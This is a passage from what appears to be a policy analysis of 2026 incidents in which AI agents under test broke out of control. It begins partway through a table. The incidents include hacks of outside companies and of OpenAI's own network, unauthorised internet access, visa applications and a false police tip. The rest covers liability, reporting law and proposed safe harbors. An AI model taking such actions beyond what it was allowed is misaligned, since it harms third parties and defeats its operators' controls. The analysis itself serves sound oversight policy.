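| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Nearly two months before Google told the public | The *Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment |
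| Anthropic model files visa applications in May and August | Up to about five months | Anthropic told the government and published an account in October |
| Anthropic model sends false police tip in July | About two months to detect, then a week or two to report | Anthropic told the police in early October |

OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Reuters also reports, in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), that some breakouts became public only because independent researchers discovered them. There have therefore probably been more incidents than developers have disclosed.

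### Which laws applied

No waiver, safe harbor or liability shield protected these tests, but the developers were in less legal danger than a person who had done the same things. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that an indictment was unlikely because the main federal hacking law requires intent, and nobody at the companies had told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not rely on that law in its current form.

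That defence may weaken as incidents recur. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argued to Johnson that only the developer involved in the first incident could say it didn't know its models might behave this way. On that view, the next company whose agents break out will find it harder to deny that it knew of the risk, though a court would still have to accept that knowing about a risk amounts to intending the result.

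Reporting laws had little effect either. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. State officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. From the beginning of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours but use nearly the same definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

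OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, as the AI Act requires developers to do after a "serious incident". The office judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI arguably owed no report, since the attack killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and may not have done serious enough damage to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

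The most serious legal threat came from American states and consumer protection officials. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. By October the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the attack, which the state's own reporting law had not required the company to disclose. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The warnings in May and June should help California argue that OpenAI could have foreseen it.

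Victims could also sue for negligence, but their losses may be modest. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. A developer could badly damage public confidence in these systems and still owe little compensation.

### Whether liability deterred carelessness

Some people propose replacing regulation with full liability for harm and few specific rules. The 2026 tests took place under nearly those conditions. No American rule specified how developers must isolate a dangerous test, so regulators would have had almost nothing to waive. Several of the leading companies still had serious lapses, which is a challenge to the argument that liability makes safety rules unnecessary during testing.

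One explanation is that the liability was too uncertain to deter developers much. Nobody knew whether the hacking law applied, how careful a court would expect a developer to be, or how a victim would prove a loss. California's suit could make every developer take the threat of liability more seriously, even if it took years to resolve.

Some of the facts suggest that developers underestimated the danger, rather than understood it and left others to bear it. OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI itself, which the company would have wanted to prevent even if no law existed, so it seems to have misjudged the risk. Penalties do less to correct such a mistake than a rule or a warning from another developer would. Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking may have been a similar misjudgement, though Uber also saved money by dropping the second operator.

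A liability shield could still do harm. There was no comparison group of similar developers protected from lawsuits, so nobody can tell how many more lapses a shield would have caused. The number of tests that went well is also unknown, and it may be very large. Developers tightened their procedures after July, but bad publicity, pressure from governments and their own alarm could each explain that as easily as fear of lawsuits.

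The timing of the visa applications suggests that developers were slow to learn from each other. Some were filed in August, after the Hugging Face attack became public and Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own. The visa test involved filling in a form, so the people running it may not have considered it dangerous. On October 16, federal agencies published advice on hardening test environments and using independent testers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing such tests, but developers don't have to follow it.

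### The White House moves from threats to leniency

The slow disclosures led the White House to threaten developers before it offered anyone relief. After Anthropic revealed the visa applications in October, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents at once and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they did not say what the consequences would be. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned the defence official Emil Michael to design a reporting system for AI laboratories, but it discussed no new laws or rules.

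The task force was more lenient when it met again on November 12, urging federal agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

Accounts differ on who would benefit from the advice. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog that gives the wrong date for the meeting, presents the advice as relief for AI developers and a reversal of the October threat. The think tank CSIS describes it as relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Reuters, citing an administration statement, supports the CSIS version. It reports that Michael discussed standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents, and that members separately discussed how critical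 infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The advice was therefore aimed mainly at companies that had been attacked, and the October demand on developers still stood.

The administration planned to send agencies a presidential memorandum containing a "safe harbor" for reports of cyber threats, according to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that relays Bloomberg's account of December 7. Agencies would have 12 months to act. They would review their policies so that people and companies that voluntarily report a vulnerability or incident, in order to repair or prevent damage, could face less liability. The plan covers incidents that no law requires anyone to disclose. An official said that companies would remain responsible for cleaning up and for preventing a recurrence.

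The memorandum would build on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats with the government. Congress had extended that law only until December 11. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups have urged Congress to renew it.

Relief for attacked companies carries less moral hazard than relief for the developer whose agent attacked them, because the victims already lose money in the attack. Some hazard remains, since a bank with poor security might escape a penalty by reporting the breach while its customers bear part of the loss.

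The plan's wording also leaves a gap that developers might try to use. OpenAI was both the source of the July attack and one of its victims. If the final policy covers any company that reports a breach of its own systems, OpenAI could have claimed relief for reporting what its agents did to its own network. The agencies could prevent this by excluding attacks by a company's own AI systems, or by limiting relief to harm the company suffered rather than caused. A memorandum to federal agencies cannot stop California's suit or a claim by Hugging Face.

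### Proposals for better incident reports

Some of the definitions such a policy needs already exist. The day after the task force's October meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. As Hoefer explains, the agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

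GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Under such a duty, OpenAI might have had to report in May, six weeks before the main attack, that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and other developers could have checked their own tests. The duty would also produce more reports, many of them about trivial faults, and officials would need the staff to read them.

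GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and better ways of tracing an agent to its developer. It would require developers to preserve specified data, plan how they will fix failures, and share what they learn. The METR investigation shows why independence and preserved data matter. METR could correct and extend its findings only because OpenAI chose to hand over more transcripts, and a less cooperative company could have refused.

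Candor is harder to require because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a frank report against the company. GovAI therefore suggests piloting safe harbors for early, candid reports. A narrow version could reduce regulatory penalties for a firm that reports promptly but leave victims free to sue. A broader one could also keep the report out of court, while letting victims prove the same facts from the developer's logs. Both would leave the developer liable for harm, so they should weaken its incentive to take care much less than immunity for the incident would.

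A safe harbor would address only part of the delay in reporting incidents. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip and then reported it fairly quickly, so leniency would have saved little time. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it told the government. Leniency or a firm deadline might have shortened that delay. For incidents that a developer has not noticed, regulators would have to require monitoring and check that it works. Leniency for polluters likewise worked best where inspectors kept visiting.
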